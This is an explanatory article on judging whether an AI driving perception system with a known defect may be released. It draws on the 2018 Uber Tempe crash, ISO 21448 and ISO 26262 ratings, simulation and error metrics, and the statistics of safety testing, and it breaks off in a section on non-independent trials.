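# Deploying an AI system with a known perception defect: judging whether it is acceptable and who should check

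## What a known perception defect is

Perception is the part of an AI system that turns raw input, such as camera images, radar echoes or recorded speech, into a description of what is there, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead or a face that matches a photograph on file. A system has a perception defect if it repeatedly misses, misreads or invents something in its input in similar circumstances. Engineers call the circumstance that brings out the error (low sun, smoke, an object of unusual shape) the triggering condition.

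Developers often know of some such defects when they release a system, and they release it anyway because they judge the flaw too small to matter. That judgement may be good, but assessing it requires knowing what kind of defect it is and who knows about it.

### From the sensor to the brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in enough detail to trace a single input through the automated driving system.

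The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software used the combined sensor data to label her, first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It predicted her path from the label and her recorded movements, but each time the label changed, it left her earlier movements out of the calculation. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it could assume that a newly labelled bicyclist in a traffic lane would ride along the lane. The software tracked the woman until the crash but did not correctly predict her path.

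Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. It had also ruled out maximum braking when braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not prevent it within its braking limits, so by design it left the response to the human operator. She had been looking down towards her phone, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

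Engineers usually divide this chain into sensing, perception, planning and control, with prediction sometimes listed separately. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), a method for analysing errors in driving automation, gives a test for where perception ends, which is whether the output has a ground truth. A perception output does, because there either was a pedestrian at that spot or there was not. A prediction can be implausible and a plan can be poor, but there is no fact at that moment for either to match. By this test, the label "vehicle" was a perception error, the loss of the woman's earlier movements was a weakness in prediction, and the one-second delay was a choice about planning. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's movements when the label changed and braked hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. These changes made the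 system better able to tolerate the same perception error.

Other applications also go from perception to decision, but the steps differ. In police facial recognition, the perception step produces a similarity score or a list of candidates, and a person makes the decision.

### Working as designed, and not good enough

Investigators found no mechanical defect in the Volvo that could have affected its performance, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

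Car makers have a standard for this situation, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It applies to functions that work as designed and still create a hazard. ISO (2022) contrasts it with an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, such as a failed part or a software bug that makes the system depart from its specification, and is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe. In ISO 21448's own example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway because its classifier is not accurate enough for that sign on that road.

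A perception module can therefore look unimportant under one standard but matter a great deal under the other. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a module that fails to identify road objects in specific conditions, even with no hardware fault. The module has the lowest classification under ISO 26262, which requires only ordinary quality management.

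ISO 21448 describes two kinds of insufficiency. A "performance insufficiency" is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. An "insufficiency of specification" is a gap in the requirements. For example, if nobody listed an uncommon road sign among the things to recognise, the system has no proper way to handle it. The Tempe car also had a gap in its requirements. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' statement that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

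The line between poor performance and an incomplete specification is less clear for learned systems than the standard suggests. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that a learned component has no traditional written functional specification; a set of training examples serves that purpose instead. Suppose a detector often misses wheelchair users because few of them appeared in its training images. Engineers could reasonably call this either poor performance or an incomplete specification, but it is a perception defect in both cases.

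A declared limitation, by contrast, is a statement by the developer about where or how people should use the system. ISO gives the example of a hands-free highway assistant "with known perception issues" whose driver must watch the road continuously. The declaration gives the driver a task but does not fix the perception issues. Developers can also set operating limits, which are the places, speeds, weather and uses for which they approve a system (in the automotive literature, its operational design domain). These limits help only if they exclude the triggering condition. Uber's limits for Tempe excluded highways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness, so a car doing 44 mph on a lit city road at night was within them.

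Under ISO's definitions, a functional insufficiency, the umbrella term for both kinds, contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established that link, engineers may speak only of a "potential" insufficiency. A developer who says "we have a functional insufficiency, but it is harmless" is therefore contradicting the standard. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that the definitions are also circular, since hazardous behaviour depends on functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which in turn depend on hazardous behaviour. "Perception defect" avoids these problems because it refers only to the mismatch between output and truth. Judging whether the mismatch leads to harm takes separate evidence.

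### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a vehicle may meet by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves through the table. When a simulator finds a layout in which the navigation software violates its safety boundaries, that layout moves from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous. Engineers then develop a mitigation, and if it works, the layout becomes known and not hazardous.

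The standard does not require the known hazardous area to be empty. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They also relay a warning that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not the amount of risk. A team can therefore clear a hundred rare scenarios and leave most of the risk in a single common one. The standard lists sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out, it provides no measure for the number and probability of hazardous scenarios.

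The table helps to separate two meanings of "minor". A developer may mean that the defect never produces hazardous behaviour, which puts its scenarios among the known and harmless, or that it sometimes does, but rarely or mildly enough to tolerate. These claims need different evidence, and a reader who sees only "minor" on a release form cannot tell which one the signatory meant.

Engineers can also know about a defect without knowing every scenario in which it occurs. For example, one may have seen a detector lose wheelchair users at dusk but not know that wet asphalt has the same effect.

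### A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians

In a hypothetical test of 100,000 pedestrians, 1,000 use wheelchairs. The detector finds 99% of pedestrians overall and 90% of those in wheelchairs. It therefore misses 1,000 pedestrians (false negatives), including 100 wheelchair users. Among the other 99,000 people it misses 900, or about 0.9%, so it misses wheelchair users roughly eleven times as often as everyone else.

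Wheelchair users are a subgroup here, meaning a part of the inputs whose error rate the testers measure separately. The testers would have learned almost nothing about wheelchair users from the overall figure alone, because the detector could have missed all of them and still found 98.1% of pedestrians.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four image datasets and reported a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. In one night-time dataset, seven of the eight detectors also missed women significantly more often than men. These results come from recorded images and do not measure crash rates, but they show that the gap between groups can depend on the lighting.

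Now suppose the detector gives every candidate object a score between 0 and 1 and reports a pedestrian when the score is above a threshold of 0.5. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.3, and the detector now finds 960 of the 1,000 wheelchair users. But false positives, which are reports of pedestrians who do not exist, rise from 50 to 500 over the same test. Most are shadows and litter bins, and each may make the car brake in front of somebody else. Uber's one-second delay was an attempt to handle the same trade-off between missed pedestrians and false positives at a later stage of the system.

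A threshold chosen in one set of conditions may also fail in another. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested lidar detectors that discard any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold using, for example, nearby cars or clear weather, then applied it unchanged to distant cars or rain. When they counted each frame as an independent observation, some thresholds allowed more wrong detections than the limit permitted. Others stayed within the limit only by also discarding most of the correct detections, each of which is a car that the planning software never receives. However, frames from one drive resemble each other, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their datasets was large enough to show whether the thresholds met the limit.

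In the invented example, the detector still misses 40 wheelchair users at the lower threshold. The developer takes two compensating measures, adding a second sensor that catches 30 of them and limiting the car to a low speed wherever wheelchair users are common. Ten misses remain, at speeds that make serious injury less likely. The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so estimating the residual risk also requires knowing how often a miss leads to a collision and how badly people get hurt. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on standards of risk and on who has the authority to apply them.

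### Why some error always remains

It would be simpler to forbid the release of any system with a known perception defect. For learned perception this cannot work.

The National Academies give two broad reasons why learned perception systems make errors. First, the signal can be ambiguous. An image of a distant object in fog, for example, may not contain enough information for anyone to identify the object. Second, learning from examples is imperfect even when the signal is good. Training data have gaps, people mislabel images, and statistical learning favours common cases over rare ones. Models also pick up accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. The Academies conclude that learned perception systems "will never be perfect". They add that the software that checks whether a vehicle is still within its operating limits may itself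 depend on learned perception, with errors of its own.

More data will fix some perception defects. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) separates weaknesses that come from "nurture", such as biased data or poor labelling, from those that come from the "nature" of neural networks, such as their sensitivity to small, deliberate changes to an image. Better training often repairs the first kind, but the second is harder to remove, so a developer who waits for a system with no known defects will wait indefinitely.

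A worse problem with making "no known defects" a condition for release is that the easiest way to meet it is to stop looking for defects. In the invented example, the team that tested its detector separately on wheelchair users would fail, but a team that skipped that test would pass with the same detector.

I find no support in the Tempe findings for the other extreme, which is to argue that because errors are inevitable, a good overall error rate is enough to judge a system acceptable and no single defect needs its own decision.

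In its investigation of the Tempe crash, the NTSB accepted that a system under development has limitations and will sometimes fail, and it held that the danger depends on the safeguards around those limitations. It criticized Uber for not adequately managing a risk the company could anticipate. A known defect differs from background error in three ways. It has a trigger that engineers can look for, so they can restrict the system, add a sensor or retrain. It recurs in every vehicle that runs the same software. And the harm may fall on one group of people, who gain little from good average performance.

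### Known to whom

ISO notes that an insufficiency can be "known or unknown at a given point in the system lifecycle", but does not specify who has to know. Who knows about an insufficiency affects what anyone can do about it.

Suppose an engineer replays a test drive and notices that the detector lost a man in a wheelchair at dusk. Only she knows, and she cannot yet tell whether it was a fluke or part of a pattern. If she logs it, colleagues can connect it with similar reports, and the company still has the record if she leaves. Once testers have measured the defect, the company has a rate, 90% against 99%, that it can compare with a limit. Once management knows, someone with the power to delay the release can do so. Once the regulator and users know, people outside the company can object, or at least take more care near a hospital.

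Things do not always happen in this order. Managers may hear of "some trouble with wheelchairs" before anyone has measured it, and customers may find a defect before the engineers do. Information also gets lost before it reaches managers. A manager who has seen only the 99% figure does not know about the defect.

Some standards require part of this reporting. As Patel and Jung explain, ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on AI in road vehicles, requires developers to identify when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its inputs and to report this to the people developing the larger system. The vehicle team therefore learns of the problem from the model team, but this requirement does not extend to telling the public.

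In Arizona, such information had not reached even the authorities. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions, and the count does not prove that anyone at Uber had identified the labelling problem that preceded the fatal crash. But investigators learned that the state, including its oversight committee and its transport and public safety departments, had collected no information from the companies to monitor the safety of their testing.

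## When a perception defect is minor

A developer who calls a perception defect minor may be making any of four claims:

- The error is small, meaning that the output is close to the truth.
- The error is rare.
- The error does little harm when the system acts on it.
- Something else, such as a second sensor or a driver, catches the error before it does harm.

Each claim can be true while the other three are false. Suppose a camera places every oncoming lorry 30 centimetres further from the centre line than it is. The error is small, but it is constant, no other sensor corrects it, and on a narrow road it can cause a head-on collision. A detector that misses lorries lying on their side makes a rare error, because few cars meet one. But when a car does, the detector misses the whole lorry at motorway speed, and nothing else will apply the brakes.

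A delivery robot that stops for shadows on the pavement detects false obstacles hundreds of times a day, and no filter removes them, but the defect is minor because the worst result is a late parcel. A car's camera may fail to detect white vans against a bright sky every afternoon. This would kill people if the car relied on the camera alone, yet it may never cause a crash because the radar detects the vans. The camera defect is minor only because of the radar, which has no defect itself. If another team removes the radar to save money, the camera defect becomes dangerous even though nobody has changed the camera software.

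The size of an error is a poor guide to harm, partly because software turns measurements into yes-or-no decisions. If a face recognition system gives a stranger a match score that is 0.01 too high, usually nothing happens, but if the error lifts the score over the threshold, a detective gets his name. The direction of an error matters too. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two wrong estimates of where a truck ahead is. Standard measures give both the same score, but one places the truck too far away, so the car may brake too late.

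### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers already have a scheme for rating hazards, in ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions. Engineers take a failure together with a driving situation and give the pair three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in that situation. E4 means more than a tenth of its operating time.
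- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the driver or other people involved could still avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could.

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict the development process must be. If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can add the numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. A driverless car's failure to detect pedestrians in city traffic might get S3, E4 and C3, and so ASIL D. Needless gentle braking on a quiet road with an attentive driver might get S1, E4 and C1, a total of 6, which is below A.

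Exposure describes the situation, not the rarity of the error, because the analysis assumes that the failure happens. An engineer who enters E1 because the detector fails on one image in a million has misread the scale. Engineers also may not lower a rating because a safety mechanism inside the system would catch the failure, since they use the rating to decide how dependable such mechanisms must be. They may count only a person's ability to avoid the harm, which they rate under controllability. The scheme therefore covers harm and, in part, whether something else catches the error, but an error doesn't get a lower rating merely for being small or rare.

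Pavlitska and colleagues applied these ratings to neural networks that perceive the road. They rated delayed perception C3, because the driver has no time to override the system, and false obstacles C2, because the driver may be able to regain control. They also chose C3 for inputs that an attacker has crafted to mislead the network, because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on. A manufacturer that moves the same detector from a supervised car to a driverless one may therefore have to raise the rating.

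Exposure depends on how narrowly the engineers describe the situation, and this weakness in the scheme matters for perception defects. "A pedestrian in the road" is common in a city, but "a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing" is not. A team can lower every rating without making the car any safer by splitting one common situation into twenty uncommon ones. ISO 26262 warns against this, but no formula gives the right level of detail.

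### One defect on two roads

The ratings also do not show at what speed a defect starts to matter. Sometimes a little arithmetic does.

Suppose a defect cuts the distance at which a car detects a stationary obstacle from 60 metres to 45. The car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it travels v metres while reacting and v²/(2 × 6) metres while braking, so its stopping distance is v + v²/12 metres. It can stop within 60 metres at speeds up to about 21.5 m/s (77 km/h), but within 45 metres only at speeds up to 18 m/s (65 km/h).

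In town, at 50 km/h, the car needs 30 metres to stop, and it stops in time with or without the defect. At 75 km/h it needs 57 metres. It stops in time with the full detection range, but with the defect it hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h. Above 77 km/h the car cannot stop in time even without the defect, but the defect makes the crash worse by raising the impact speed, for example from about 52 km/h to about 71 km/h when the car is travelling at 90 km/h.

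The verdict "harmless in town" is therefore reasonable if the road is dry. The table gives the highest speed from which the car can stop under other assumptions. The braking figures for wet roads are illustrative. The 9 m/s² figure comes from Tempe, where police found that Uber's Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on the dry road, according to the NTSB.

| Road and braking | Reaction time | Top speed, 60 m range | Top speed, 45 m range |
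|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 9 m/s² | 1 s | 90 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Dry, 6 m/s² | 1 s | 77 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Dry, 6 m/s² | 2 s | 63 km/h | 51 km/h |
| Wet, 4 m/s² | 1 s | 66 km/h | 55 km/h |
| Very wet, 3 m/s² | 1 s | 58 km/h | 49 km/h |

In the bottom row, a car without the defect can stop in time from 50 km/h, but a car with it cannot. Someone who optimistically assumes hard braking on a dry road could argue that the same defect is minor up to 75 km/h. The detector is identical in every row, so the entry "reduced range, minor" on a form is incomplete without the speed, road surface and reaction time. A developer who caps the car's speed to deal with the defect relies on the same assumptions.

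The formula also depends on assumptions that are easier to overlook. The obstacle must stand still and be in view from far enough away. If a child steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, the lost range is irrelevant. The detector must also report the obstacle correctly, and keep doing so, once the car is within 45 metres.

### Replaying recorded scenes

Most defects cannot be described by a single distance. For example, a detector may lose an object for half a second or swap its label. Engineers then need a way to trace the error through the software.

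The cheapest way to test a perception defect's effect is to replay a recorded drive. Engineers run the perception software on the stored sensor data, compare its output with what was really there, and check what the planning software would have done. The data include real conditions such as glare and dirt on the lens, and engineers can repeat the test exactly.

But the recording does not change when the software makes a different decision. If the software decides to brake three seconds in, the images at four seconds still come from a car that did not brake. Replay can therefore show where a new decision first departs from the old one, but it becomes less reliable after that. Engineers call this kind of replay open-loop testing. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that, without feedback,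 it cannot show which errors would trigger a dangerous response and which the planner would compensate for by replanning. Replay is also limited to recorded scenes, and few recordings contain even one near-collision, let alone enough for statistics.

### Injecting errors into a closed loop

In a closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change its next sensor inputs. If the simulated car brakes, a pedestrian ahead is further away and looks smaller in the next image than if the car had kept its speed. Engineers first run a scenario with perfect perception, then inject errors and count the collisions. For example, they might delete the pedestrian for half a second or move a truck two metres back.

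*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed replacing the sensors and the perception software with a perception error model, which removes the need to simulate camera images. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a model that takes the true list of surrounding objects and returns the list that the real perception system would have produced, errors included. The driving software receives and responds to W + E, where W is the true world and E is the error.

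Piazzoni and colleagues built their models from the output of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives. For each object, the model first simulates whether the system detects it, then adds an error to its distance and angle. The chance of detection depends on where the object is, how much of it is hidden, and whether the system detected it a moment earlier. Because of that last condition, the model can produce runs of misses, which often occur on the road. Ten misses in a row are much worse than ten scattered over a minute, even though the average miss rate is the same.

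They then compared three sensor setups, running each 500 times in three scenarios and counting any approach within one metre as a collision. When a pedestrian crossed unexpectedly, the camera-only car came within a metre in 99.2% of runs. The cars with lidar alone, or with lidar, camera and radar together, never did. All three setups detected the pedestrian at a similar rate, so comparing detection rates alone would have shown little difference between them. The camera-only car came too close because its model placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the driving software did not recognise the coming collision.

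Adding a slow car ahead made the camera-only setup safer. The share of dangerous runs fell to 59% because the software drove more slowly when there were two obstacles. This effect would be hard to predict from a list of perception errors.

The results depend on the accuracy of the perception error model. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that a model is valid only if the car behaves similarly with the model and with the real perception system, which requires physical tests when the model comes from real data. Checking that the errors have the same size and distribution is easier, but they consider it arguably less effective. Any triggering condition missing from the data will also be missing from the model. The results also apply to only one version of the driving software, which another team may soon rewrite.

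### Scoring errors by their consequences

Running thousands of simulations for every new version of a detector is expensive, so developers also rely on common scores such as mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many it reports that aren't there. mAP ignores context. Kaul and colleagues note that standard metrics penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

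One remedy is to measure how much an error changes the planned path. Engineers run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and score the difference. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced such a metric, and non-experts agreed with it significantly more often than with existing detection metrics. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights each error by how sensitive the plan is to that road user. The most consequential errors of the detector it examined were false detections of objects right beside the car, which a team searching only for missed pedestrians would not have noticed.

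These scores depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that engineers should compare them only with scores from the same planner, and should verify that planner first. I would put the second point more strongly, because a fault in the planner can hide a fault in perception. If a planner does not react to people crossing outside a crosswalk, failing to detect them does not change the plan, and the metric will rate the miss as harmless.

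Kaul and colleagues use physics instead of the planner to calculate the hardest braking that a missed object would have required. For a stationary object at distance R, a vehicle with speed v and reaction time t must decelerate at v²/(2(R − vt)). In the earlier example, the defect raises the required deceleration at 50 km/h from about 2.1 to 3.1 m/s², which passengers would hardly remark on. At 75 km/h, the increase is from about 5.5 to 9.0 m/s², which is an emergency stop on a dry road and impossible on a wet one.

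The severity of a false detection can be measured by adding up the speed the car would lose to needless braking. In one recording, a tracker reported a non-existent object roughly 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², so someone checking frame by frame would have called the error minor, but over the whole episode the car would have lost 26 km/h.

On two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose. This supports the view that most perception errors do not matter much, though different thresholds would give different shares, and up to 35% of the errors were not below the chosen ones. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors that deserve a closer look, but say the metrics are "not substitutes for closed-loop safety validation".

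Liao and colleagues checked their metric against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The metric scores a detector higher if it covers the whole object as seen from the car and doesn't place it further away than it is. A version that combines this measure with a standard score had a correlation of 0.925 with collision rates, against 0.699 for mAP. That makes it clearly better for choosing between detectors, but it is weaker evidence about one known defect, which a good overall score can hide. *EPSM* (2025) scores object detection and lane detection together, since errors in the two can interact.

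### Stating how much error the controller tolerates

Engineers can also start from the controller and work backwards. They first define a set of safe states, such as those in which the car is in its lane and can still stop. A perception contract then specifies, for each true state, which perception outputs are acceptable. It has to meet two conditions:

- Correctness: if perception stays within the acceptable outputs, the controller keeps the car in the safe states.
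- Conformance: the real perception system does stay within them, in all the environments that the contract covers.

At 70 km/h on the example's dry road, a simple contract would require perception to report any stationary obstacle within 51 metres. A detector with a range of 60 metres meets this contract, but one with a range of 45 metres does not. Such a contract defines "minor" exactly, because a defect is tolerable if the output still meets the contract.

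Conformance is hard to establish. Engineers can sometimes prove correctness mathematically because they have equations for the controller and the vehicle. They have no such equations for a neural network's perception in fog, so they check conformance on data, which may not contain the triggering condition. Someone must also decide in advance which environmental factors to include.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used a contract in reverse while the car was driving. Their software inferred which true states could have produced each perception output, and the controller acted on the riskiest. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the perception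 system's real errors did not fully conform to the contract, which they had learned from data.

### The Tempe crash as a test

Uber's car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, judging by stopping distance alone. Its radar picked her up about 107 metres away, and a car doing 44 mph needs about 52 metres to stop under the example's assumptions. But this calculation also assumes that a detector will keep reporting an obstacle correctly once it has found it, and Uber's did not. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified her.

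| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
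| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it lost her earlier movements and went back to predicting that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that she would follow a lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. She was walking across the lanes the whole time. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for that plan to work.

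Before the crash, someone could have called the error minor in three of the four senses. It looked small because the sensors kept detecting the pedestrian and only the label was wrong. A test that gave the planner one frame at a time would probably have rated most of the wrong labels as harmless, because the harm came from the sequence of labels. Even when the software labelled pedestrians correctly, it did not assign those away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It had to predict crossing from their movements, which it could do only if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously.

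People crossing in the middle of the block were foreseeable, although the error might also have looked rare because Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. The operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing there, and their training covered it. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along that stretch of road, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. Exposure under ISO 26262 depends on the situation rather than the error.

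The possible harm at 44 mph was serious, so the case for releasing the car onto public roads depended on something else catching the error. The human operator was one safeguard. The Volvo's own emergency braking could have been another, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

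Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking logic but not whether the Volvo would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, tested recognition more directly on a closed course, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

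The deliberate one-second delay is harder to judge. The NTSB accepted that a developmental system produces false alarms and that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable. But in the stopping-distance example, an extra second lowers the safe speed with the defect from 65 to 51 km/h, so a delay meant to avoid reacting to false alarms can use up the margin that makes a late detection tolerable.

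Removing the delay alone would not have saved the pedestrian. Based on the NTSB's times and speeds, she was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency, and stopping from 43 mph at the system's limit of 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres. Uber had also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking but had only 1.2 seconds. After the crash, Uber raised this cap to 20 m/s³ and removed the delay.

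Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version labelled the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a scene it had already studied. The new version also combined many changes, so the test cannot show which of them would have been enough. Uber told investigators that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices.

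## How much testing supports a claim of no effect

Uber's statement that removing the braking delay had not increased false alarms doesn't specify how many chances for a false alarm the tests contained or how large an increase they could have detected. Suppose the cars had braked needlessly twice in 1,000 miles before the change and twice in 1,000 miles after it. Uber would have seen no increase, but with so few events the true rate could easily have doubled.

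A developer can truthfully say "we saw no effect" after a single trial, because that only reports what happened during the tests. To support the claim that the system has no effect larger than X, the developer needs to state X and run enough trials that a larger effect would very probably have changed the results. No number of trials can reduce X to zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

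(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three says that if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3, so a team that expects a failure or two should plan a longer test.

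The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. People often misread it as meaning that the system is 95% likely to be good, but that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good before anyone tested it.

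### Fifteen relevant encounters

A test record with no failures is weak evidence about a condition that rarely occurs in it. Suppose a detector has trouble with pedestrians against low sun, and low sun occurs in 1 of 200 encounters. Then 3,000 random encounters contain about 15 relevant ones. If the detector misses no one in those 15, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate in low sun is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. A detector that missed one in ten pedestrians against low sun would still have about a one in five chance of detecting all 15.

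The overall claim of 1 in 1,000 still holds, since 18% of 1 in 200 is about 1 in 1,100. But the developer already knows about the low-sun defect, and only 15 of the 3,000 trials test for it.

Targeted testing solves this problem by creating the triggering condition on purpose. After 300 trials in low sun without a failure, the bound on the failure rate in low sun falls to 1%. A team that waited for low sun to occur by chance would need about 60,000 encounters to reach the same bound. The bound on the overall rate is 1% multiplied by how often low sun occurs. If that is 1 in 200 encounters, the overall bound is 1 in 20,000. The team also needs evidence for how often low sun occurs. On an east–west commuter road where it occurs in 1 of 20 encounters, the same detector could fail in 1 of 2,000.

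Targeted testing works only for a trigger that engineers have identified. If the real trigger is low sun on wet asphalt, 300 trials on a dry track will miss it.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often make the more modest claim that a change has not made the system worse. Suppose a team tests the old and new versions, and each fails 20 of 1,000 trials, or 2%. The standard error of the difference between the failure rates is √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), about 0.63 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that in each direction, or about ±1.2 points. The new version could therefore fail in 3.2% of cases, 60% more often than the old one did in testing.

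"No statistically significant difference" is therefore a bad criterion for release. Smaller tests are more likely to find no significant difference, even when there is one. If the change had raised the failure rate from 2% to 2.5%, an ordinary significance test on 1,000 trials per version would fail to detect the increase nearly nine times in ten.

Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. The team states in advance the largest worsening it would accept, called the margin, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a worsening that large. Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The team also has to choose two error rates:

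- A version that is worse by the full margin should pass at most 5% of the time.
- A version that is exactly as good as the old one should pass 80% of the time. This is the power of the test.

The number of trials per version is then (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 9,700. The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. With only 1,000 trials per version, the power would be about 20%, so four out of five harmless updates would fail the test, which gives developers who test too little a reason to test more.

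Running both versions on the same recorded scenes can reduce the amount of testing needed, because only the scenes on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 1% of scenes, and each version does better on half of those, about 2,500 scenes are enough to compare the detections.

Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. If a system fails 2% of the time, a margin of half a percentage point allows a quarter more failures. Several updates can each worsen the system by less than the margin but together exceed it, so a team should compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the last release.

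### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that, once the failure rate is known, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Frames from a video break this assumption, because a detector that misses a man in a dark coat will probably miss him again a thirtieth of a second later.

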